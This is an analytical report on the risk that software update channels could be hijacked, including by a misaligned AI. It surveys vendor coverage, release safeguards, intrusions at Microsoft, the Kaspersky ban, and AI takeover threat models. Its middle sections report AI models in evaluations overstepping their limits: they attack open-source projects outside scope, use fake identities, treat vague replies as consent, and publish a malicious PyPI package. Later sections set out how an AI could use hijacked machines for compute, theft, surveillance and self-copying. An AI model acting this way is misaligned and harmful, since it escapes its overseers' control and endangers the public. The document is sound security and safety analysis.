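**Machines that are offline or hold updates back.** Coverage is an upper limit on how many machines an attacker could reach, and large organisations are often slow to install updates. Geer and colleagues report how long 300 companies took to repair known flaws. Companies with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 47 days longer than those with up to 500 to fix half of the flaws that nobody was yet exploiting, and 157 days longer to fix three-quarters. If a large company held back ordinary updates for that long, it would miss a malicious version that the supplier withdrew within a month. But the data include repairs that staff make by hand, so automatic updates probably arrive much sooner.

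The count includes PCs that still run Windows 10, because Microsoft can reach them through new versions of Edge and data files for Defender. Neowin's *Statcounter reports massive Windows 11 market share increase* (2026) puts Windows 10 at 26.45% of Windows desktops in February 2026, after ordinary support had ended. These PCs receive fewer updates than before, or need a special enrolment to get them. A phone whose maker has stopped sending system updates should not be counted if the maker's channel was the only one on it, but Google Play normally still works on such phones.

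A supplier may make a separate edition of its product for one country, with its own servers or keys. An intruder in the main channel might not reach these machines, even though traffic statistics list them under the same name. The estimates treat Chinese phones separately but don't adjust for national editions of Windows, so they may slightly overstate Microsoft's coverage.

**Servers and industrial equipment.** Most servers run some form of Linux and get updates from several suppliers or from the cloud company that owns them, so Microsoft's updates would reach a much smaller share of servers than of PCs. Factory and power station equipment often runs for years without an update, and some of it has no internet connection. An attacker who reached most of the world's PCs could still be unable to directly reach many of the machines that keep the electricity on.

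The table counts a browser and an operating system equally if each can run code. Counting only owners that can replace the kernel changes little for home computers, where Microsoft would reach 76% and Microsoft and Apple together 93%. It changes the answer for phones, because Google can't send a new kernel to most Android phones. Apple would then reach the most phones, about 27%. If Samsung made a fifth of the phones in use and the next three makers a tenth each, an attacker would need the channels of three owners to reach more than half of all phones, and those of five owners would reach about 77%.

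## How hard would it be to take over one of the largest channels?

Those estimates assume that an attacker already controls the channel. Taking over a channel at Microsoft, Google or Apple would probably be much harder than at the small suppliers in most of the known cases, but nobody outside these companies can say how much harder. Intruders have broken into Microsoft's systems several times, but there are no reports that any of them sent Microsoft's customers a malicious update. AI models can now break into simulated company networks that earlier models could not, but there seems to be no published test of an AI against a realistic copy of a large vendor's release system.

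### Safeguards on a release

Large suppliers use several safeguards to keep malicious code out of their releases, and outsiders can check some of them better than others.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Build systems separate from office computers | Someone who breaks into an employee's laptop altering the program | Very little, unless the company publishes its design, as Mozilla does |
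| Review by a second programmer | One person slipping in harmful code | Changes to Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome; parts of Apple's systems; almost nothing in Windows |
| Controlled signing | Staff or intruders signing files of their own | Whether a file has a valid signature, but not who could have requested it |
| Testing | Releases that crash or misbehave | Public test versions, but not internal tests |
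| Gradual release | A bad version reaching everyone before somebody notices | Roughly how fast a new version spreads |
| Outside scrutiny | Harmful code staying hidden for long | The released files, though mostly as compiled code |

Google has published a fairly detailed account of an internal system that lets a program run on Google's servers only if a second person has reviewed its code and a trusted system has built it. This does not prove that Chrome and Android releases go through the same checks. Microsoft's progress reports on its Secure Future Initiative security programme describe tighter control of its build systems, but outsiders cannot verify this.

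Testing and gradual release work best against accidents, because a faulty program usually fails soon after installation. Malicious code can stay inactive at first, as it did at SolarWinds' customers. Security firms routinely compare new versions of Windows and Chrome with old ones to see what the supplier has fixed. They might well spot harmful code in a release that everyone receives, but probably not in one sent to a few chosen machines.

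Several safeguards together are only as strong as their independence. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of getting past each of four. If the four fail independently, the chance of getting past them all is 1 in 10,000. But a single administrator's account may open several at once. If getting past one raised the chance for each of the others to 50%, the overall chance would be 1 in 80. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.)

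### Intruders at Microsoft

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens, which prove to a service that someone has already signed in. They read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

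The hackers could not use the stolen key to sign code, and the Board reported no malicious update. However, Microsoft could not establish how they had obtained the key, one of its most sensitive secrets, so it can't be sure what else they could have reached.

Microsoft disclosed another intrusion in January 2024, this time by Russia's foreign intelligence service, which had read some senior managers' email. In March it added that the hackers had used what they found to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft reported no changes to the code and no malicious update, and said it had found no evidence that the hackers had compromised the systems it runs for customers. The same service had viewed Microsoft source code during the SolarWinds operation, through an account that Microsoft said could read the code but not change it.

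ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, viewed a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting in May 2026 at which a staff member took comfort in the idea that adversaries did not have the company's source code. Colleagues corrected him. "It might not be this week's source code," one said, but "it's out there." Microsoft told ProPublica that it designs its security expecting that attackers may get hold of code.

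Stolen source code makes it easier to find flaws in a product, but it doesn't let a thief change the product or publish a release. Both groups of hackers were spies who wanted information, and they may never have tried to tamper with an update. The lack of a malicious update is therefore only weak evidence that Microsoft's release safeguards would have stopped them.

### The test update of 2015

In 2015, Windows Update offered customers around the world an update so odd that many suspected someone had hijacked the channel. More than 12 hours later, Microsoft said it had "incorrectly published a test update" and was removing it, according to a statement reproduced by the technology news site OSnews.

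Whoever published the file presumably had legitimate access to the release system, so the mistake is poor evidence of how easily an outsider could get in. But one error was enough to send a test file to customers, despite whatever safeguards Microsoft had at the time. Microsoft did not explain which check failed, and its controls may have changed a great deal since.

### Insiders and governments

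An employee with the right access would not need to break in, and might deceive or recruit any colleague who has to approve the release.

The clearest example is XZ Utils, an open-source compression package found in most versions of Linux. A contributor called Jia Tan, whose real identity is unknown, spent more than two years earning the trust of its maintainer, gained the power to publish releases, and released versions containing a backdoor. A Microsoft developer discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mostly test and early-release editions of Linux. The same approach should be harder at large companies, which check who they hire, but their products also contain open-source code.

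A government could instead order a supplier to send a malicious update, and the supplier's own staff would take it through every safeguard. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign special software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. Since 2018, Australian law has let officials require companies to build new means of access, though not ones that create a "systemic weakness". Such orders are better suited to targeting a few suspects than a billion machines, because a mass attack would be hard to keep secret and would harm the government's own citizens.

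### Unrequested attacks by AI models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied whether models attack software suppliers without being asked. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI gave Astra simulated security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The instructions listed the systems Astra was allowed to attack. Other AI models simulated everything outside, including the people Astra contacted, so no real system was at risk. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such attacks.

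In 29.2% of runs, Astra tried to get malicious code into an open-source project outside the exercise as a way to complete its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. The exact percentages come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which describes the attacks as completed, but the paper's counts include some attempts that the project's simulated maintainer blocked.

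Astra created false identities, sometimes offered harmless contributions before the malicious one, and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It acted against outside targets much less often when its instructions were clearer. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks, it did so in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 after the researchers added that anything not listed was out of scope. It asked for permission in 82% of the runs in these scenarios. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it took this as consent in 44% of runs.

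Souly and colleagues think Astra may have attacked partly because it recognised the simulation. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office work, Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass controls or take destructive actions. Both could be right, since AISI had told the model to break into something and OpenAI tested more ordinary tasks.

These attacks would also be much harder to carry out against a platform vendor. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and a single volunteer may decide whether to accept it. Outsiders can't propose changes to Windows, although they might get one in through the open-source code that Microsoft uses.

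Models have attempted such attacks on the real internet too. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued one during AISI's testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes another exercise, in which Mythos 5 got further. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python code. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's systems.

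Mythos 5 used a new package rather than hijacking an existing update channel, so nobody had already installed it. Some of the machines that picked it up were automated scanners. The figure of 15 therefore doesn't measure how far a bad version of a popular package would spread.

Anthropic at first considered the incident closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Its later assessment was harsher, finding that Mythos 5 had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond solving its exercise.

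### Can AI break into a well-defended company?

In December 2026 AISI reported that two models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

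AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated security software but no staff watching for intruders, and one of Windows' security features was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own.

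A large vendor should be harder to attack than Zero Energy, because it has people looking for intruders day and night. Full control of one of its research networks would not be enough to publish a release. But it also has far more staff, accounts and old systems, any of which might let someone in. The Russian hackers who read Microsoft's email first got in through an old test account.

Other tests suggest that the models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model failed most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges and all of its "elite" ones. These tests did not include GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra found ways to run commands on a computer through its browser and to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. An attacker could use flaws like these against individual machines without touching the supplier's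 update channel. The flaws would not by themselves give access to the supplier's build system, but an attacker might use them against the computers of the supplier's employees.

The closest real case is Hugging Face, a platform that distributes AI models and datasets. In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and got into Hugging Face's production systems. Neither Anthropic nor Help Net Security mentions tampering with the files that users download, though both describe the incident only briefly. The case shows that AI agents can break into a company that many programmers rely on, but Hugging Face is much smaller than Microsoft or Google and may be easier to break into.

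### AI on the vendors' side

Suppliers also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model for this purpose. According to slides from the Microsoft meeting that ProPublica reported on, in April 2026 alone the model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. It found hundreds of critical and important flaws across products such as Microsoft 365, Teams and Copilot, most of them still unrepaired in mid-May. A manager described a "mad dash" to fix what they could by 31 May, when they expected the rest of the world to catch up.

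On 14 July Microsoft released fixes for at least 570 flaws, almost three times the record it had set in June, according to Krebs on Security (2026). ProPublica counted more than 600, probably because Krebs leaves out flaws in Chromium, which Edge is based on. Microsoft attributed the increase to the use of AI to find flaws.

These were flaws in products, not in the systems that build and release them. But Microsoft uses its own products, so fixing these flaws probably makes its release systems harder to attack too. The record number shows effort, but nobody knows how many flaws remain, and an attacker may need only a few. Microsoft was putting off fixing minor flaws, but Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that four minor flaws used together can be as serious as a major one.

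About 50 Microsoft employees had access to Mythos Preview. A misaligned model used to find flaws in Microsoft's software could read source code that outsiders would have to steal. It could leave some flaws unreported or, if it also wrote the repairs, add new ones. ProPublica's account contains no sign that this happened. The main protection would be human review of each change, but reviewers have less time per change when they must check hundreds every month.

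AI also makes delaying updates riskier, because every repair gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes. Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable told Krebs on Security that Mythos Preview had produced working demonstrations for 13 of 14 known flaws that Microsoft had considered less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The NCSC now advises organisations to install repairs within hours, not days. Krebs suggested that ordinary users might wait a few days before installing July's updates, in case they caused problems. If most organisations follow the NCSC's advice, they will be exposed to known flaws for less time, but a malicious release would reach more of their machines before anyone could withdraw it.

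## What would code execution on most machines give a misaligned AI?

An AI that could run code on most of the world's computers would gain an enormous amount of private information and could cause disruption on an unprecedented scale. It would gain less computing power than might be expected from the number of machines, because most have weak chips, little fast memory and slow connections. Whether it could overpower humanity would depend heavily on how long it kept its access. No such attack is known to have happened, so any estimate must be based on arithmetic, laboratory tests and argument.

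### Computing power

Large AI models run very slowly on ordinary processors, so an AI would mainly want machines with a fast graphics chip, which does many calculations at once. The power it could use is roughly:

usable power = machines × share with a suitable chip × speed of each chip × share of the day available

Microsoft counts 1.6 billion Windows devices. Nvidia's RTX 3060 is a reasonable example for estimating speed, since it was the most common single graphics card among users of the games store Steam in July 2026, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec*. The card can do at most about 50 trillion calculations a second at a precision that AI models commonly use. A well-written program might achieve 30% of that, or 15 trillion. The share of Windows PCs with such a card, and the hours an intruder could use them without annoying their owners, are guesses.

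For comparison, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts one of the largest data centres, a Microsoft site in Atlanta, at about 3 × 10²⁰ useful calculations a second.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows PCs with a suitable chip | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Hours available per day | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Average calculations per second | 1 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 24 × 10²⁰ |
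| Equivalent in large data centres | One-third | 1.3 | 8 |

(Epoch's figure assumes faster, less precise arithmetic. On equal terms the home machines might do up to twice as well.)

On the central guess, all the world's Windows PCs together would provide about as much computing power as one or two large data centres. That is less than a tenth of the AI computing power that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025, and data centres have grown since. The central guess may also be too high. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, under 1% of the Atlanta site. An intruder wouldn't need volunteers, but would have to work with the same unreliable mix of machines.

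### The memory limit

A model runs well only if it fits in the fast memory of the chips that run it. Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), about as many as some of the larger models that companies offer for download. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 525 GB, so it would need about 44 home machines with 12 GB of free graphics memory each.

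Assuming 12 GB of graphics memory is generous for most home computers. In Steam's July survey, 25.9% of users had 16 GB and 25.32% had 8 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs*, but Steam's users are gamers, who probably have more graphics memory than most people. HotHardware also suspects that the 16 GB group includes many machines with weaker, built-in graphics chips that share the computer's ordinary memory.

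The 44 machines would have to work as a chain, each doing its share of the calculation for every token (a word or part of a word) and passing the result to the next. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes a delay of a tenth of a second on consumer connections. At that rate, one token takes 4.4 seconds, and a long task of 100,000 tokens takes about five days. A data centre producing 50 tokens a second would finish in about half an hour.

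Machines in the same city would have shorter delays, and a chain could work on many tasks at once, so the total output might still be large. But each task would be slow, a serious handicap against human defenders who could respond within hours. Chains would also break when people switched off their computers. If each machine had a 5% chance of going offline in a given hour, a chain of 44 would have a 90% chance of losing at least one in that hour. Spare machines could fill the gaps, but setting them aside would leave fewer chains.

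### Tasks that suit millions of weak machines

A model with 20 billion parameters, compressed in the same way, needs only about 10 GB and fits on one good home computer. Copies of it could sort through files, write personalised messages or look for flaws in software with little communication between them. The network would also suit searching for a solution, because each machine can try different answers and report only the best. More computing power helps with hard problems. AISI found that the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve depends on how much computing they may use.

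Training a new model as capable as the best available is much harder. Epoch AI calculates that training a model of 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years with the simplest method and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Newer methods let machines work alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging compressed results. The AI company Pluralis reports using more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics chips to train a model over the internet, though that model was much smaller, with 7.5 billion parameters.

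Researchers disagree about whether frontier models can be trained across scattered computers. In March 2025, Ege Erdil, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, considered frontier training across ordinary computers almost impossible. Epoch later concluded that frontier training over the internet is probably feasible, and that the main obstacle is assembling enough chips. A hijacked update channel would remove that obstacle by giving the AI control of enough chips.

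Memory and time would still be obstacles. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a single copy of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model would need around 1,400 home machines. Adding more copies also brings diminishing returns. Epoch roughly extrapolates that training across 10,000 nodes takes six times as much computation for the same result. With that penalty and the central estimate of computing power, a frontier training run of 3 × 10²⁷ calculations would take almost a year and a half, and somebody would very probably notice before it finished.

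About 1,600 data-centre chips would be more useful for training a model than millions of home PCs. Rahman estimates that 101 sites with 16 such chips each, joined by ordinary internet connections, could match the computation used to train GPT-4 within about two years. The hardware would cost $91 million. The resulting model would be noticeably worse than one trained in a single place with the same computation, and the estimate extrapolates far beyond published experiments. With either kind of hardware, adapting an existing model would be easier than training a new one.

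### Passwords and money

Code running with administrator rights on a PC can collect saved passwords, documents and the tokens that keep people logged in to websites. These often remain useful after the malicious code is removed. An AI that controlled most office PCs for an hour might be able to get into their owners' other systems for weeks afterwards, including servers that the update channel doesn't reach.

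Some of those logins would give access to better computers. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips do about as much work as 120,000 home PCs each available for four hours a day, and they don't have the home PCs' memory and connection problems. So the administrators of a few data centres could be more valuable targets than the population of a large city. But the best-protected accounts also require a physical security key, and companies watch expensive chips closely.

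Human spies can't read the files of a billion people. An AI could search more of those files by having small models go through each machine and report only what mattered, though a small model would miss things.

An AI could use stolen money to rent computers and pay people to act for it. If it took $100 from the owners of 1% of Windows machines, it would have $1.6 billion. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that would rent about 90,000 H100s for a year. Keeping the money would be harder than taking it, because banks can freeze accounts and reverse many transfers, and they would probably suspend online payments if thefts appeared everywhere at once. Cryptocurrency transfers are much harder to reverse, but large thefts are visible and can crash the currency's price.

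Smaller thefts over a long period might escape notice, especially as automated payments become normal. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined over 1,000 finance tools that developers had made available to AI agents. A growing share of the new tools let agents make transfers or trades themselves, whereas earlier tools mostly let them read and analyse data.

### Watching and impersonating people

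With access to microphones, cameras and messages, an AI could learn what people knew and planned. The most useful people to watch would be those trying to stop it, such as security staff at Microsoft or officials coordinating a response. It could also send messages from someone's real account, in that person's style and with details from earlier conversations. Such messages might persuade a finance manager to approve a payment or an engineer to approve a software release.

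Models are already fairly persuasive without such help. AISI found that larger models shift people's political attitudes more in conversation, and that extra training in persuasion increases the effect. It also found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the web, and didn't end up believing more misinformation. Neither result shows how people would respond to a message that seemed to come from their own boss.

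Secrecy matters a great deal because once people knew that an AI could forge messages from colleagues, they would start to check important requests in person. Few organisations could work that way for long, but emergency teams could.

### Disruption and control

A destructive update would need very little computing power or skill. If 80% of Windows machines installed it, about 1.3 billion would stop working, 150 times as many as in the CrowdStrike outage. If each machine took a technician half an hour to repair by hand, a million technicians working eight hours a day would need 80 days. Many people could repair their own machines, but hospitals, shops and transport companies would need help at the same time, and some of the data would be permanently lost.

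Wiping most of the world's computers would be a catastrophe, and people would die. But it would not put the AI in charge of anything, because a wiped computer can't run the AI's code, steal passwords or send messages. An AI that wanted to use the machines would have to leave most of them working. It could threaten to wipe them unless governments met its demands, but the threat would reveal the break-in and give defenders a reason to disconnect as many machines as they could.

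Brief access is therefore enough to cause disruption and steal secrets, while computing and surveillance become more valuable the longer access lasts. Under the central estimate of their computing power, the machines could do only about 1% of the calculations for a frontier training run in one day, even without losses.

### Can an AI copy itself onto other machines?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, argues that shutting down servers would no longer stop an AI that could copy itself reliably, because other copies would keep running elsewhere.

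AISI has tested models on 11 simplified tasks related to self-copying, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on other machines and keeping access. A hijacked update channel would help with installation and access. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to copy itself. As of late October 2026, its blog listed no newer self-copying results.

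Others have since published stronger results. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a server and start a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own parameters, so they copied an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of runs. All these rates exclude runs in which the model refused. In another test, Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and spread through servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help.

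The servers in these tests were easy targets, each with one simple flaw, no further defences and a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports an experiment closer to a hijacked update channel, because the agent started with full control of the target machines. It set up a copy with its own local model in 68.8% of 32 attempts. When the copy could use a shared model elsewhere, the rate was 93.8%. Copying is therefore fairly reliable on suitable machines once an agent has access, but few home PCs are suitable.

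Storing a copy of a model is much easier than running it. A single large hard disk could hold the 525 GB model in the example, though sending it over a typical home connection would take about 19 hours. A frontier model would first have to obtain its own parameters, which its developer normally keeps on guarded servers. Access to the developer's office laptops might help it steal them but wouldn't guarantee success.

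### Could the owner clean up through the same channel?

If the channel's owner regained control of it, they could send out a clean version, as cPGuard's maker did. This works only if the infected machines still accept the owner's updates and the clean version can remove everything the bad one installed. Malicious code with enough privilege can stop the updater, as happened with eScan, or hide in firmware, where it survives reinstalling the operating system. Another company's channel might still work, but malicious code in the kernel could interfere with that too. The machines' owners would then have to repair them by hand.

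A clean-up that fixed 99% of 1.3 billion infected machines would still leave 13 million, more than crashed in the CrowdStrike outage. Some would be computers that were switched off during the clean-up and came back online weeks later. Fixing 99% would be an excellent result against ordinary criminals, but if an AI could hide a complete copy of itself on one disk, nobody could be sure that the danger was over.

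A clean version also can't make stolen passwords safe again. Everyone affected would have to change them, preferably on an uninfected machine, but many people reset their passwords through email accounts that the AI might also control. The channel's owner might struggle even to produce the clean version if its engineers relied on the same misaligned model to write and check their code.

### Could such access be decisive?

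In his 2022 blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky makes a well-known argument that AI could overpower humanity. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AIs with roughly human abilities coordinate against people. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Those copies could earn money, do research and run more copies until they rivaled humanity in numbers and resources.

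Karnofsky argues that AIs would guard against people unplugging their servers by looking for an "AI headquarters", a place where they could operate safely. They might persuade, pay or threaten people into renting property for them, or trick a company into thinking its servers were doing useful work. From there they could develop weapons, build robots or break into computers worldwide until they could disable or control most of everyone else's equipment.

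Hijacked update channels would give the AIs much of that last ability early on. They would also hinder the defenders, who would need the same computers to organise a response. But the channels would not provide enough computing power for the hundreds of millions of AIs that Karnofsky describes. On the central estimate, home PCs could run about 600,000 chains at a time, each holding one slow copy of a large model. Karnofsky's AIs would run on hardware that companies had bought for AI, so his argument depends much more on the growth of data centres than on access to ordinary PCs.

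Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* describes a takeover of this kind in unusual technical detail. An AI called Clippy escapes from a research project, steals cryptocurrency and spends it on cloud computers. The connections between these computers are too slow to train a new model from scratch, so Clippy uses them mostly for search. It then finds a flaw in Linux, uses it to infect a billion machines and puts small versions of itself on the weaker ones. Governments and companies shut down parts of the internet within a week, but too late to stop it.

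The story includes the memory and connection limits, but they are overcome by an invented discovery that cuts decades of training to days. Its figure of a billion machines also looks too high. By the story's own figure, manufacturers make just over 100 million separate graphics chips a year, so most of a decade's output would have to be still in use and vulnerable. The story is useful for seeing how the steps might fit together, but it isn't evidence that they would work.

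Defenders might notice sooner, because millions of noisy, overheating PCs would give security researchers plenty of samples to study. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would do little to reveal secret training, because the machines could disguise the modest amount of data they exchanged. But his example is a developer with a limited number of hidden sites, while hijacked PCs have owners who may complain.

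Disconnecting everything would be much harder. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American think tank RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines a global internet shutdown, high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and the use of specialised AI against a rogue one. He finds none of them reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), which adds that a complete shutdown would be nearly impossible and economically devastating. Cutting only some connections would still break many of the chains. The most useful hardware is in large data centres, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Those companies could switch them off if they realised in time that they should.

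The AI would also depend on people to run the power stations, replace failed parts and make new chips, so if it wrecked the economy, it would soon lose its electricity. Karnofsky answers that it could recruit human allies, and stolen money and secrets would make that easier. But it would need a great many of them, in ordinary jobs, until robots could do the work. This dependence on people is probably the best reason to doubt that access to computers alone would be decisive today, though it will weaken as robots improve.

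The AI would also be unable to directly reach many military networks, factories and power stations. It might use stolen passwords to get into those with some connection to the outside, but it would need a helper on site to get into properly isolated ones.

A patient AI might want to run code on only a few thousand laptops, those belonging to data centre administrators, AI developers, security teams and release engineers at other suppliers. These could provide much of the useful access, with a far smaller risk of discovery. Access to a billion other machines would mainly add the ability to disrupt everything at once.

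## Why do governments ban foreign software over its update authority?

A government can inspect a foreign program and find nothing wrong, but the supplier can send different code the next day, perhaps only to a few chosen machines. A clean inspection therefore offers little protection if another government can give the supplier orders.

A government can make this argument without evidence that the supplier has misbehaved, as long as the supplier can run code on important machines, a hostile state could compel it to send a malicious update, and nobody would stop that update in time. Whether a state can compel the supplier depends on law and politics, and democracies may have that power too, as the FBI's dispute with Apple showed. Suppliers usually answer that independent experts could check their updates.

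### The case against Kaspersky

In 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove the products of Kaspersky, the Moscow antivirus company, according to IBM. In June 2024 the Department of Commerce banned the company from selling its security software to anyone in the United States.

Commerce acted under a 2019 executive order that lets it block technology deals with suppliers controlled by a foreign adversary if the deals pose an "undue or unacceptable risk". Kaspersky was the first company to receive a final decision under this order, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*. The case took almost three years, starting with the Justice Department's request for a review in August 2021. Commerce sent Kaspersky its provisional findings in October 2023.

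Commerce explains in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* that Russian law requires Kaspersky to help the FSB, Russia's security service. The company did not dispute this. Its software runs in the kernel, so Russia could use it to read a customer's files or to "install or inject new malware" through updates. Commerce was worried about both the program code and the signature library, the data that describes known malware. Someone could write signatures that search for secret documents instead of viruses.

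Commerce also thought Russia could make Kaspersky withhold signatures from chosen customers, so that their antivirus would miss known malware. Or, it thought, the company could tell Russian hackers which machines had unpatched flaws, without sending any malware itself.

Commerce did not accuse Kaspersky of sending a malicious update. In 2017, American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used the company's software to find secret files on the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). Kaspersky confirmed that its software had copied such files from a customer's machine in 2014, but said it had deleted them and had not shared them with anyone. Even if the newspapers were right, this was a misuse of the software's scanning and required no new program code.

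The ban on new sales began on 20 July 2024, and Kaspersky had to stop sending updates on 29 September. Fenwick's *BIS Prohibits Transactions with Kaspersky Lab in Its First Final ICTS Determination* explains that existing customers could legally keep the software. But without new signatures, it would soon miss recent malware. The ban would have left these customers without updates, as Commerce feared Russia might do.

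Kaspersky (2024) replied that the decision was based on "theoretical concerns" and the geopolitical climate, and that Commerce had not thoroughly evaluated its products. Kaspersky said in July that it had offered to let an independent reviewer check its software, including its database updates and detection rules.

Commerce put its detailed reasons for refusing in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't fully judge them. A reviewer who had to approve every update before release could make a hostile one much harder to send. But antivirus companies issue new signatures many times a day, which leaves little time to study each one. A reviewer would also struggle to notice if Kaspersky chose not to write a signature. These two problems make Commerce's refusal defensible, although a public explanation would have made it more convincing.

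### The antivirus that replaced itself

Kaspersky had about a million American customers to hand over before the deadline. Axios' *Kaspersky offloads U.S. antivirus customers to Pango Group* (2024) reported on 5 September that Pango, an American company, would move them to its own antivirus, UltraAV.

The switch began on 17 September. On Windows PCs, a Kaspersky update removed the company's antivirus and installed UltraAV. Mac and phone users had to install UltraAV themselves, according to Slashdot's *Kaspersky Defends Stealth Swap of Antivirus Software on US Computers*.

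Many people discovered the switch to UltraAV only when they turned on their computers. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky’s US Exit Sparks Outrage as UltraAV Takes Over Systems Without Consent* reports that Kaspersky had sent emails, which many customers missed, but that no notice appeared on their machines beforehand. Pango disputed this, saying the program had shown notices. It also said customers could have avoided the switch by cancelling their subscriptions, according to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete*. Some people who removed UltraAV found it came back after a restart.

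Kaspersky had installed another company's program on a very large number of PCs without asking their owners. Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, saw this as proof that the ban was right. "They had total control of your machine," he wrote.

Kaspersky could cite the same event in its own defence, because it had used its power to keep customers protected, under a deadline that the US government had set. The ban also gave Russia three months' notice that it would lose access to these machines, and nobody has reported that Russia attacked them in that time. This is some evidence against a planned mass attack, though Russia might have quietly used a few machines.

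The switch also showed that non-Russian companies can have this power too. Pango, which few customers had heard of, now had the same control over these PCs. It had become a separate company only two days before it announced the deal. SecurityWeek adds that UltraAV's engine apparently came from an Indian company, Max Secure Software.

### Other American measures

Most of the other well-known American measures were less directly about updates.

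| Measure | Main stated ground | Effect on products already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky ban, 2024 | Russian control, data and updates | Updates had to end after three months |
| Removal of Pushwoosh, 2022 | Security, mainly the risk to data | Two agencies removed the code or the app |
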